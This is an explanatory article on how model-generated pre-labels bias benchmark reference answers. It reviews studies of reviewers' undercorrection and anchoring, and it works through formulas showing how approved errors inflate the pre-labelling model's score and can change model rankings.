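# Model-assisted labelling in evaluation datasets: measuring its bias and auditing the reviewers

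## How model suggestions get into benchmark answers

In model-assisted labelling, a machine-learning model proposes a label for each item and people check the proposal. The label might be a category, the outline of an object or the answer to a question. *Improving annotation quality* (Beck, 2025) defines annotation as assigning such a label to an instance, for example a piece of text, an image or a PDF file. Teams use the method both for training data and for the benchmarks that measure models. The particular risk in a benchmark is that people checking a model's answers sometimes approve a wrong one, which then becomes part of the standard for scoring that model and other models.

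A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring. The reference answer is the one the benchmark treats as correct, and a model's score is usually the share of items on which its output matches the reference answer. Scores therefore measure correctness only as far as the reference answers are right. Errors in these answers can matter a lot, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of difficult questions from many fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions in this benchmark had an unphysical or incorrect reference answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, reports that eight models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. Neither figure measures the effect of pre-labels, since a reference answer can be wrong for many reasons.

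### One item from pre-label to release

Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions about company accounts and uses a model, A, to propose the first answers. One question asks by what percentage a firm's revenue grew last year. Revenue rose from 50 million to 60 million, so the right answer is 20%. A divides the increase by the new figure instead of the old one and proposes 16.7%. This is a pre-label, an answer from a model that a person sees before deciding, and A is the pre-labelling model.

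Without a pre-label, the annotator (the person who labels the item) would read the accounts and work out the answer. Here the screen already shows 16.7%, and the annotator only has to accept or replace it. The annotator is now a reviewer, a person or model that approves or changes a proposed label. The annotator finds both revenue figures, sees an increase of 10 million, and approves. A second reviewer may then look at the item. If this reviewer changes the answer to 20%, an adjudicator, the person who resolves conflicts between labels, chooses between the two. If the second reviewer also approves, the team publishes 16.7% as the reference answer without adjudication. Review, second review and adjudication together make up the review layer, which is all the checks between the first label and the published one.

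Both reviewers saw the label they were checking, which is called dependent review. In independent review, a person labels the item again without seeing any earlier label, and the team then compares the results. An independent reviewer would have had to choose a denominator for the percentage without seeing 16.7% on the screen.

A recent driving benchmark was built in much the same way. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft explanations of why a car braked, yielded or changed lane in recorded traffic. One expert checked each draft and another audited the result. The experts corrected wrong annotations and dropped ambiguous cases they could not resolve. The paper describes the second expert's audit as independent, but it is dependent review in the sense above because the second expert audits an existing annotation, even if the two experts never confer.

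### Why teams start from a model's answer

Checking a model's suggested labels is usually faster than labelling from scratch, and few teams could label millions of images without that help. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model for outlining objects in images and video, describes a labelling system in which a model proposes outlines, reviewers accept or reject them, and people redraw the ones that fail. Using other models for part of the reviewing more than doubled output compared with a human-only process.

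The argument that correction also gives better labels goes back much further, to the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) reports an experiment from the start of the project on part-of-speech tags, which mark a word as a noun, a verb and so on. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected four others that a program called PARTS had already tagged.

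| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program's tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Average error against a benchmark version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting the program's tags was faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging by hand. (A later paragraph of the paper gives the corrected text's error rate as 5.4%, which would erase the gain in accuracy, but the paper's other figures fit 4.0%.) The speed result is hard to dispute. The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark version was made by converting the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and carefully correcting them by hand, and PARTS had itself learned from Brown Corpus material. Annotators who left the program's tags alone could match the benchmark partly because both drew on the same corpus.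 All four annotators also did their hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected the program's tags.

Higher consistency could also mean either that the program has removed careless slips or that annotators have all left the same suggestion in place. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections". Their method still spread, and *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) traces it through later projects for German, French, Arabic and many other languages.

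### Four ways a model can shape the answers

**Shown suggestions.** A model's suggestions get into the answers most directly when the annotator sees them, as in the example. Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi (2026), in *VERA-Hand*, built a benchmark for programs that locate the joints of a hand in video. They started with the output of one such program, MediaPipe Holistic, and manually corrected every sampled frame in two passes several months apart. A later audit of 3,500 frames still found 268 (7.7%) that needed correction. MediaPipe Holistic is also one of the six programs that the benchmark compares, so any of its output that remains in the labels could raise its score. It places 0.579 of the joints within the permitted distance on all the hands, but only 0.439, the lowest of the six, on the subset that the paper calls bias-free. That subset leaves out about 3,400 hands where the program's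 output almost coincides with the final label. Some of the drop would occur without any bias, because leaving out the hands on which a program did best would lower any program's score. The advantage MediaPipe Holistic gets from its suggestions is therefore probably between 0 and 0.14.

A model can also review labels that came from people or from another model. For *iWorld-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate interactive environments, three models checked 330,000 video annotations that GPT-4o had supplied. People inspected only the 61,380 clips (18.6%) on which the three models disagreed, and they could see both the original label and the models' verdicts. Of all the annotations, 98.8% stayed the same, which leaves about 4,000 changes, or roughly one in fifteen of the inspected clips. Annotators did not receive the other 268,620 clips, so any error that all three models missed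 would have stayed in the dataset. Model checks also help repair older benchmarks. *HLE-Verified* combined expert review with cross-checks by models, and some of the gain that models show on its revised items could come from answers that moved towards what models tend to say.

**Model filtering** uses models to decide which questions stay in a benchmark, without changing the reference answers. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, started with 68,214 questions. After removing broken and duplicate items, the team ran four models in turn and discarded any question that one of them answered correctly, which left 3,466. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of decision tasks for European executives, uses a milder "difficulty gate". One model answers each question five times, and a model from a different family grades the answers against a checklist. The question fails the gate if the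 average score is above 60%. Model filtering can raise the share of wrong reference answers, because when a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question stays in.

Disagreement with a model can also be used to select items. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which tests whether models can infer a speaker's attributes from text, gave extra weight to items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the old labels, and had people label those items again. The primary annotators did not see the model's output. The paper still warns readers about Claude's scores, because Claude helped choose the questions.

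**Undisclosed chatbot use.** Annotators may consult a chatbot without telling anyone, and its answer then acts as an unrecorded pre-label. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from paid online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that about a third of workers use one. These figures are for written answers, and a worker who asks a chatbot which category to tick leaves even less evidence.

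### Approved errors and needless changes

A reviewer who sees a pre-label may approve a wrong one, which is called undercorrection, or change a right one, which is called overcorrection. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong pre-labels that reviewers approve, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right pre-labels that they change. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) uses both terms in an experiment on people who checked AI suggestions. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) also warns that reviewers may let inaccurate labels pass or judge acceptable ones too harshly, and adds that reviewing can be almost as tedious as annotating.

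In the invented benchmark, model A is right on 80% of the 1,000 questions. Reviewers approve 30% of its wrong answers and change 3% of its right ones.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-label is wrong (200)** | 60: undercorrection | 140: error caught |
| **Pre-label is right (800)** | 776: correct approval | 24: overcorrection |

If reviewers give the right answer whenever they change a wrong pre-label, the published benchmark has 84 wrong reference answers, 60 of which are model A's mistakes.

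Those 60 errors distort a comparison between models more than 60 random misprints would. If a second model, B, is also right on 80% of the questions, random misprints would take about 48 correct answers (80% of 60) from each model's score, and the two would stay level. The approved errors favour A. If A gives the same answers in the test as it gave during labelling, it is marked correct on all 60 questions, even though it got them all wrong. B loses a point wherever it gives the right answer. On the revenue question, the benchmark marks 16.7% as correct and 20% as a mistake. More questions would reduce random noise but not this gap, because the same labelling process would produce more of the same errors.

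Model-specific bias is the advantage that pre-labels give the model that made them over other models. Model-shared bias is the advantage they give other models that make similar errors. For example, if B also divides by the wrong year, it also gains on the revenue question, while a third model that answers 20% loses. Berzak and colleagues found both effects in grammatical labels that people had made by correcting software output.

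A model that drafts a benchmark's labels does not always score higher than other models, because it benefits only if it repeats its earlier answers when tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the decision annotations for the driving benchmark of Huang and colleagues, and experts agreed with 84.69% of them before making corrections. Yet Gemini scored only 54.9% on the multiple-choice questions about driving, about level with the 53.6% of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini had the car's recorded future path while labelling, but in the test it had to answer from camera images and accompanying text.

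Errors from model suggestions do more harm in an evaluation set than in a training set. A model trained on many examples can average out some of their mistakes, and if it learns a systematic one, a test with sound reference answers will show the loss. There is usually no further test to check a benchmark, so when its reference answers favour one model, the resulting gap in scores looks like an ordinary difference in ability.

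### What "human-verified" tells a reader

Benchmark papers often describe their answers as human-verified, but the term doesn't indicate how many errors the check caught. Even a very light check can qualify. For the Penn Treebank, Marcus and colleagues report that annotators proofread over a million words of parsed text at about 4,000 words an hour, a pace that let them find gross errors but not check every finer decision.

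The figures that accompany the phrase often measure agreement between the model and its reviewers rather than the accuracy of the labels. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025), a benchmark for systems that search documents before answering, reports 97% agreement between model and human judgments on a sample of 200 queries, and 92% initial agreement on the labels that mark which pages hold the evidence. It concludes that verification "ensures" labels of high fidelity. But when reviewers miss a model's error, the error counts as agreement. In the invented benchmark, reviewers approve 836 of the 1,000 pre-labels, so agreement is 83.6%, although model A is right on only 80%. The team's log gives the totals of the table's two columns, 836 approvals and 164 changes, but the team can't split them into rows without knowing which pre-labels were wrong.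 Huang and colleagues state that their percentages describe agreement before correction "rather than final-label accuracy".

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark on checking claims in peer reviews, reports a more informative figure. Most of its labels are automatic, but people labelled 300 claims by hand, and the automatic labels matched their consensus on 90.3% of them. The remaining 9.7% is an estimate of how often the automatic labels are wrong, as long as the people did not see those labels first. It does not measure how well a reviewer would have caught the errors.

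An auditor is someone outside the review layer who measures how well it works. One way to do this is to insert planted errors, labels the auditor knows to be wrong, and see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers approve 15 of 50 planted errors, their undercorrection rate on those errors is 30%. This rate applies to the rest of the dataset only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's own errors.

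## How far reviewers follow the labels they are shown

In the invented benchmark, reviewers approve 30% of model A's wrong answers. In one large experiment, reviewers approved between 18% and 69% of wrong answers, depending on the kind of mistake. Other experiments show that suggestions also change people's answers on questions with no single right answer.

Researchers use two designs to measure how far reviewers follow suggested labels. In one, people label items with and without suggestions, and the researchers compare how closely each set of labels matches the model's. This shows how far suggestions change the answers, though not always whether the answers improve. In the other, people review labels that include planted errors, which gives an undercorrection rate directly, but only for the errors the researchers chose.

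### Two parsers and three sets of reference answers

Berzak and colleagues measured how much a program's score rises when people make the reference answers by correcting its output. Their main task was dependency parsing, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on (its head) and names the relation between them. In "she reads books", "books" depends on "reads" and is its direct object. A program that does this is called a parser, and its score here is the percentage of words whose head and relation both match the reference answer.

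The team took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and made three sets of reference answers. For the human-made set, one person labelled each sentence from scratch and a second person reviewed the labels. For the other two sets, one person corrected the output of the Turbo parser and another corrected the output of the RBG parser. The team assigned these roles among five students at random for each sentence, so no set had the better annotators. All five had trained for two months and then spent five months labelling similar essays. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. They had to approve each line by deleting a marker on it, which made it harder to skip a label without reading it.

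| Reference answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers are level on the human-made answers, but a benchmark corrected from Turbo's output would put Turbo 4.3 points ahead, and one corrected from RBG's output would put RBG 3.5 points ahead. The average of these two leads, 3.88 points, is the model-specific bias.

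Each parser also scores higher on answers corrected from the other's output than on human-made ones, RBG by 2.8 points and Turbo by 2.1. The average, 2.47 points, is the model-shared bias. A parser therefore gains about 6.3 points in total when people correct its own output, and roughly three fifths of that is an advantage over the other parser.

By the same scores, Turbo's output differs from the human-made answers on 17.7% of words, but the reviewers who corrected it changed only 10.8%. They did not make about four in ten of the expected corrections. This fraction only approximates the undercorrection rate, because Turbo may have been right on some of the words where the two differ, and both labels may be defensible on others.

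The student who had not worked on a sentence ranked its competing labels without knowing their source. The students preferred the human-made label in 57% to 64% of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. Correcting a program's output therefore gave somewhat worse labels here, whereas Marcus and colleagues had found that it gave better ones. One reason may be that a second person had reviewed the human-made labels, a step the Penn Treebank experiment did not include.

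The ranking also distinguishes harmful approvals from harmless ones. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the two parsers proposed, judges preferred the human-made label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, the preference fell to about 52% for parts of speech and for relations, which is close to chance, and to 58% for heads, which is still statistically significant. The labels behind the model-specific bias were therefore mostly mistakes, while many of the shared ones were as good as the human-made label. Some of the 2.47 points may be credit that the parsers deserved but didn't get because of errors in the human-made labels.

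Berzak and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people review the labels that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch. This would keep much of the time savings and avoid most of the model-specific bias. A benchmark made this way would still have some model-shared bias, from any mistakes the parsers have in common.

### Suggestions on interpretive tasks

Syntactic labels follow written guidelines, so a reviewer can usually work out which label is right. Many benchmarks use less strictly defined labels, such as the theme of a passage. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this kind of labelling with 410 paid online workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination recorded in New York. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism", and could pick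 several or none. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label became part of the reference answer if at least three chose it.

One group worked without suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text under the excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. A fourth group saw the form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of .47 against reference answers that people had made alone and .79 against those that people had made with its text suggestions, although its output was the same both times. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, rose from .44 to .79 when people used its suggestions to make the reference answers. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4 rose from .28 to .82.

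These scores reflect a large change in which labels workers chose. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of workers chose was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. The overall picture of the conversations also changed. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data appeared 4 times in the unassisted answers and 19 times in the answers made with text suggestions.

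Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted workers were more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the other workers, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation for the shift.

It is hard to tell how many of the new labels were mistakes, because Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key and workers' agreement on these themes was low to moderate to begin with. When five people choose separately from 20 options, their choices vary and few labels get three votes. Showing all five the same suggestion can bring their choices together, so part of the rise may come from this reduced variation rather than from workers approving errors. Either way, GPT-4's score on the resulting benchmark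 rises by .32 even though the model is no better at the task.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four experts in international policy on transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. The experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Each of the four interviews went to one expert with suggestions and another without, which balanced out differences between people and between texts.

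The team measured agreement between each expert and GPT-4 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Average agreement was .44 without suggestions and .72 with them. It rose for every expert, but by very different amounts, from .60 to .62 for one and from .29 to .84 for another. Excluding one expert who was interrupted, they also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The paper reports a very small p-value for the difference in agreement, but the test treats each paragraph as a separate observation. Because there were only four experts, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

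An earlier stage of the same study, in which the four experts drew up the list of topics to assign, shows how suggestions can affect what people leave out. Two experts worked alone and proposed 14 and 21 topics. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended up with 14 and 12, mainly by merging or deleting GPT-4's topics and seldom adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of these five, policing and surveillance, came up in about 6% of the first set of interviews. A benchmark that accepts several labels or answers per item can lose valid ones in the same way, since a reviewer who is busy checking the proposed answers may not look for missing ones.

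### Which errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 paid online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence giving the emissions for one year and category "according to the AI". Workers marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Some figures were planted errors that imitated mistakes language models had made on the same kind of table, and the correct figures came from an earlier expert annotation.

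Every participant saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test the effect of first impressions. The results come from the other seven, four of which were wrong. The last column below applies the detection rates to the 200 questions that model A gets wrong in the invented benchmark.

| Kind of error | Share caught | Wrong answers approved if all 200 were of this kind |
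|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented value | 82% | 36 |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% | 46 |
| Value that breaks the annotation rules | 31% | 138 |

Reviewers can catch a misspelt value by checking it carefully against the table. When a value appears in the table but breaks the rules, they also have to know why it doesn't count. Model A's answer of 16.7% for revenue growth is an error of this second kind. The 30% undercorrection rate in the example would fit a model whose errors are about four fifths slips such as misspellings and one fifth rule violations.

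A detection rate of 31% is worse than guessing between two options, so most people must have believed that the wrong figure was right. The suggestion may not be the cause, because the experiment had no group without suggestions and some workers might have misapplied the rule on their own. If so, clearer instructions or better-qualified reviewers would help more than hiding the suggestion. Difficult rules also led people to reject right answers. On one table the suggested figure was correct, but only someone who knew two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity could tell, and 21% of workers approved it. The experiment contained at most seven wrong suggestions, so each rate in the table is based on very few examples.

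*Bias in the Loop* also tested whether people correct less when correcting takes more work. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to reject it. The abstract emphasises that workers who had to supply a value engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The results section also reports fewer corrections and more undercorrection in this group, but less overcorrection. The group's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, and a regression controlling for workers' age, sex, attitudes and other traits found no difference in accuracy. The extra work therefore changed the mix of errors more than their number. This change is still bad for a benchmark, because an approved error favours the model that made it. The paper suggests having one group of people flag errors and another supply the right values.

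Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. They did not do measurably better than the rest, perhaps because the bonus was small and unlikely, or because they were already doing their best. Workers who began with three wrong suggestions later performed much like those who began with three right ones, though ten tables may be too few for trust to build up.

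Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable views approved more wrong suggestions, while sceptics rejected more right ones but were more accurate overall. Workers who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the more favourable respondents, which suggests that an ordinary pool of online workers leans towards trust. This is only a correlation, so making reviewers more sceptical might not bring the same gain in accuracy.

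### Studies in which suggestions helped

Some studies found that suggestions improved the labels or did not make them worse. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 social science students to sort tweets by their stance on government measures against the pandemic. Seven students worked without suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and seven saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's answers as they worked. On 60 tweets with expert labels, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those using the fixed model and 83% for those whose model kept learning.

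This is a large gain, but it came from unusually good suggestions. The 60 test tweets were among the 200 expert-labelled ones, and the suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time in one group and 94% in the other. On expert-labelled tweets held out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time. Students who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97% and 94%, better than the groups did. The test hardly measured undercorrection, because only two to four of the 60 suggestions were wrong.

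The remaining tweets are better evidence that the students kept thinking for themselves. The students accepted roughly 70% of suggestions, and this share stayed level across the two rounds. Many of their corrections fixed obvious mistakes. For example, the model had labelled a tweet about a Hamburg bar's new door lock as a comment on government policy, probably because it contained the word "measures". But the remaining tweets had no expert labels, so it isn't clear how many less obvious mistakes the students accepted. Beck and colleagues also removed one student who had accepted almost every suggestion in less than a second each. That was reasonable, but a project that didn't record working times would have kept those labels.

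Beck and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found no measurable bias in expert annotators working on parts of speech, clinical trial announcements and educational texts. Some of the favourable studies, including the one on clinical trials, measured quality by how well annotators agreed. *Bias in the Loop* points out that agreement can overstate quality when all the annotators have seen the same suggestions.

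Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) make a stronger case in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, which compares correcting a parser's output with labelling from scratch on Czech syntax. Four annotators, in two balanced pairs, worked on eight texts of 1,250 words. For each text, one pair corrected the parser's output and the other labelled from scratch. The pairs swapped roles from text to text, so nobody saw a text twice. With no other aids, the corrected labels were 95.0% accurate on heads and relations and the labels from scratch were 94.5% accurate, a difference well within the margin of error. Mikulová and colleagues conclude that correcting a parser's output is faster and gives more consistent labels without lowering their quality.

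Mikulová and colleagues' parser scored about 91% on a slightly stricter version of the same measure, so reviewers had few errors to miss. The tie in accuracy is also less reliable if the answer key was not independent of the parser. Even a genuine tie would leave room for bias, because parser mistakes that reviewers approved favour the parser, while an equal number of random slips would not. The study shows that good pre-labels need not make a dataset less accurate, which is compatible with Berzak and colleagues' finding that parsers gain from labels corrected from their own output.

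### When people approve a model as often as the official answers

If people often accept what they see, their approval of a model's answer is weak evidence that it is right. This makes it hard to interpret a result about existing benchmarks from *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021). The study was about entity linking, in which a program finds names in a text and links each one to the right Wikipedia article. For eight benchmarks, the researchers collected the links made by two programs and the official reference answers. Online workers then opened the links one by one and could approve, replace or remove them. They made more than 167,000 judgments.

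Both programs did poorly under the usual scoring, which requires an exact match with the official answer. When people checked the links, they accepted almost all of them, and they accepted the programs' links about as often as the official answers or more often.

Ding and colleagues conclude that exact matching is too strict. For instance, a program that marks "chancellor" where the official answer marks "German chancellor" loses the point, even though both link to the same article. If they are right, the programs' scores were too low, and some official answers were wrong or needlessly narrow.

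Workers may instead have approved links because the links were already there. The paper mentions the default effect, people's tendency to accept the option in front of them, as a difference between checking an answer and producing one. This could explain why nearly everything passed, but it cannot fully explain why the programs did as well as the official answers, since workers saw those in the same way. Still, when almost every link passes, the check can barely distinguish a good source from a slightly worse one. A worker may also find a familiar wrong article more convincing than an obscure right one.

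Both readings are probably true in part. Mixing in links known to be wrong would help to separate them. If workers rejected nearly all of these, their approval of the programs' links would be much stronger evidence that those links are correct. Ding and colleagues included a control task and excluded workers who failed it. That removes careless workers but doesn't show how often the others approve a wrong link.

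### Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Researchers usually attribute these results to anchoring or automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1974 with numerical estimates. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output. Anchoring should occur whether a person or a machine made the suggestion, while automation bias should depend on people knowing that a machine made it and on how much they trust machines.

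There is some evidence for both anchoring and automation bias. The reviewers in the parsing experiment did not know which labels came from a program, so trust in machines can't explain why they left so many of the parsers' labels unchanged. Schroeder and colleagues found that telling people the suggestions were AI-generated made little difference to how often they accepted them. This points to anchoring. But the workers in *Bias in the Loop* read on every screen that the figure came from an AI, and those who liked AI missed more errors, which is consistent with automation bias. A team that hides the source of its pre-labels may therefore reduce automation bias, but it should still expect anchoring.

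Reviewers also follow labels because approving is usually less work than correcting, which may be why workers made fewer corrections when they had to type in a new value. Another reason is that a suggestion is evidence. If a model is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who can't decide between two answers for an item is sensible to choose the model's. Across a whole benchmark, however, this keeps the model's mistakes on the questions that people find difficult.

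A suggestion also changes the order in which people consider labels. According to Beck and colleagues, they first decide whether the suggested label is correct and consider others only after rejecting it. On the revenue question, a reviewer who asks whether 16.7% could be right will find figures in the accounts that produce it, and may never ask which year's revenue belongs in the calculation.

### What separates the results

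Three of the experiments measured people's agreement with a model both when they saw its suggestions and when they did not. The experiments used different scales, but they can be roughly compared by the share of the original disagreement that disappeared once people saw the suggestions.

| Experiment | Task and annotators | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions | Disagreement that disappeared |
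|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzak and colleagues | Syntax, trained students | 82.2% | 88.5% | 36% |
| Choi and colleagues | Topics in interviews, policy experts | .44 | .72 | 49% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Themes in conversations, online workers | .47 | .79 | 60% |

Subjectivity probably explains part of this order. When several labels are defensible, a reviewer has little reason to reject the one on the screen. The policy experts moved further towards the model's labels than the students did, despite their expertise. This comparison is imperfect because the models, measures and people all differ.

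Expertise helps when it lets a reviewer see that something is wrong. The low detection rate for errors of rule suggests that subject knowledge matters most for mistakes that look plausible. A trained accountant, for example, would be more likely than an online worker to question the 16.7% figure. Expertise helps less when the choice is a matter of interpretation. Berzak and colleagues expected their students' long experience to weaken the effect, so less experienced annotators might have followed the parsers even more closely.

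A better model gives reviewers fewer wrong answers to approve, which partly explains why the Czech and German studies look reassuring. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, however, if improving a model removes misspelt values sooner than misapplied rules. Suppose model A were right on 95% of the 1,000 questions instead of 80%, and reviewers approved 69% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. About 35 of its errors would then reach the benchmark instead of 60. The reference answers would be more accurate, even though reviewers caught a much smaller share of the mistakes.

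The interface can strengthen or weaken the effect. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the suggestions were highlighted, and as little as 28% when they appeared as text. Without suggestions the figure was 8%, so showing them at all mattered much more than how they were displayed. In the parsing experiment, the bias persisted even when the form made reviewers act on every line.

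## How an accepted suggestion changes scores and rankings

Approved errors raise the pre-labelling model's score by an amount that depends on the model's true accuracy and on how often reviewers undercorrect and overcorrect. The effect on a ranking also depends on how often the competing models give the same answers as the pre-labelling model.

### The pre-labelling model's own score

Let *a* be the share of questions that the pre-labelling model answers correctly, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. If the model gives the same answers in the test as it gave during labelling, it earns a point wherever reviewers left its pre-label alone. Its measured score *m* therefore has two parts, the right answers that reviewers kept and the wrong answers that they kept:

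*m* = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

Model A in the invented benchmark scores 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 83.6% instead of 80%, because it gains 60 questions from approved errors and loses 24 to overcorrection.

Pre-labels raise this score only if *u* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as large as *o*. That ratio is 4 for a model that is right on 80% of the questions and 19 for one that is right on 95%. With the same reviewers, a 95% model would score 93.7%, which is below its true accuracy. It could still have an unfair lead, because other models also lose points when reviewers overturn right answers.

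### A tie that becomes a lead of 7.2 points

Model B is also right on 800 of the 1,000 questions. It is right on 700 of the 800 that A gets right. On A's 200 errors, B is right on 100, repeats A's wrong answer on 50 and gives a different wrong answer on 50. If reviewers treat all of A's errors alike, the scores are as follows.

| What reviewers did with A's answer | Questions | A marked correct | B marked correct |
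|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a right answer | 776 | 776 | 679 |
| Changed a right answer | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed a wrong answer | 140 | 0 | 70 |
| Approved a wrong answer | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **836** | **764** |

B scores 76.4%, so two equally good models end up 7.2 percentage points apart. The 60 approved errors put A 75 questions ahead. B had the right answer on 30 of them, and each of these widens the gap by two questions because A gains one and B loses one. On 15 others B made a different mistake, so only A gains. On the last 15 B made the same mistake as A, so both gain. A then loses 24 questions to overcorrection and B loses 21, which reduces A's lead to 72.

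The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of which matter more than others:

- **Wrong pre-labels that reviewers change become right.** If reviewers put a new wrong answer on 14 of the 140, B would lose about 7 points and A none, and the gap would grow to 7.9 points.
- **Right pre-labels that reviewers change get an answer that neither model gives.** This hardly matters. B is wrong on only about 3 of these 24 questions, so it could gain at most 3 points.
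- **A repeats its answers.** If A gave some other answer on 20 of the 60 approved errors, the gap would fall to 5.2 points.
- **Reviewers approve 30% of A's errors whether or not B shares them.** Mistakes that several models make may also look more plausible to people. Suppose reviewers approved 60% of the errors that B shares and 20% of the rest. They would still approve 60 in total, but B would score 78.9% and the gap would be 4.7 points.

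### When the bias changes a ranking

Leaving overcorrection aside, the benchmark gives the same scores on average as a mixture of two answer keys. One key is correct and has a weight of 1 − *u*. The other consists of A's own answers and has a weight of *u*. On the correct key, A and B both score 80%. On A's answers, A scores 100% and B scores 75%, because it agrees with A on 750 questions. If *b* is B's true accuracy and *d* is the share of questions on which the two models give different answers, then

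A's measured lead = (1 − *u*)(*a* − *b*) + *ud*

For equally accurate models, the lead is the undercorrection rate times the rate at which the models disagree. The table gives this lead in percentage points. The rates of 18% and 69% come from *Bias in the Loop*.

| Wrong pre-labels approved | Models differ on 10% of questions | Models differ on 25% | Models differ on 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
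| 18% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 69% | 6.9 | 17.3 | 24.2 |

An overcorrection rate of 3% would take off at most half a point. The standard error of the gap between A and B on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so a bias of one point is hard to tell from chance, but a bias of 7 points looks like a reliable difference between them.

A more accurate model can also rank below a less accurate one. With *u* at 30% and disagreement at 25%, B has to be almost 11 percentage points more accurate than A to match A's score. If B were right on 88% of the questions, including 160 of A's 200 errors, and repeated A's answer on 30 of the other 40, it would score 81.9%, still behind A's 83.6%. Once reviewers approve more than half of A's errors, even a model that is always right scores lower than A, whatever A's accuracy.

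Under the same mixture, and without overcorrection, another model's score rises if it agrees with A more often than it is right, and falls otherwise. B agrees with A on 75% of the questions and is right on 80%, so the approved errors lower its score by a net 1.5 points. The two parsers that Berzak and colleagues tested agreed with each other on 87.3% of words but matched the human-made labels on only about 82%, so each should gain from labels corrected from the other's output. Given how much each parser's score rose on labels corrected from its own output, the formula predicts gains of 2.1 points for RBG and 1.6 for Turbo, but the actual gains were 2.8 and 2.1. The formula may underestimate the gains because reviewers more readily approved labels that both parsers proposed. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of .62 against GPT-4's labels and .44 against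 those of unassisted people, so it would probably gain from a benchmark people labelled with GPT-4's help.

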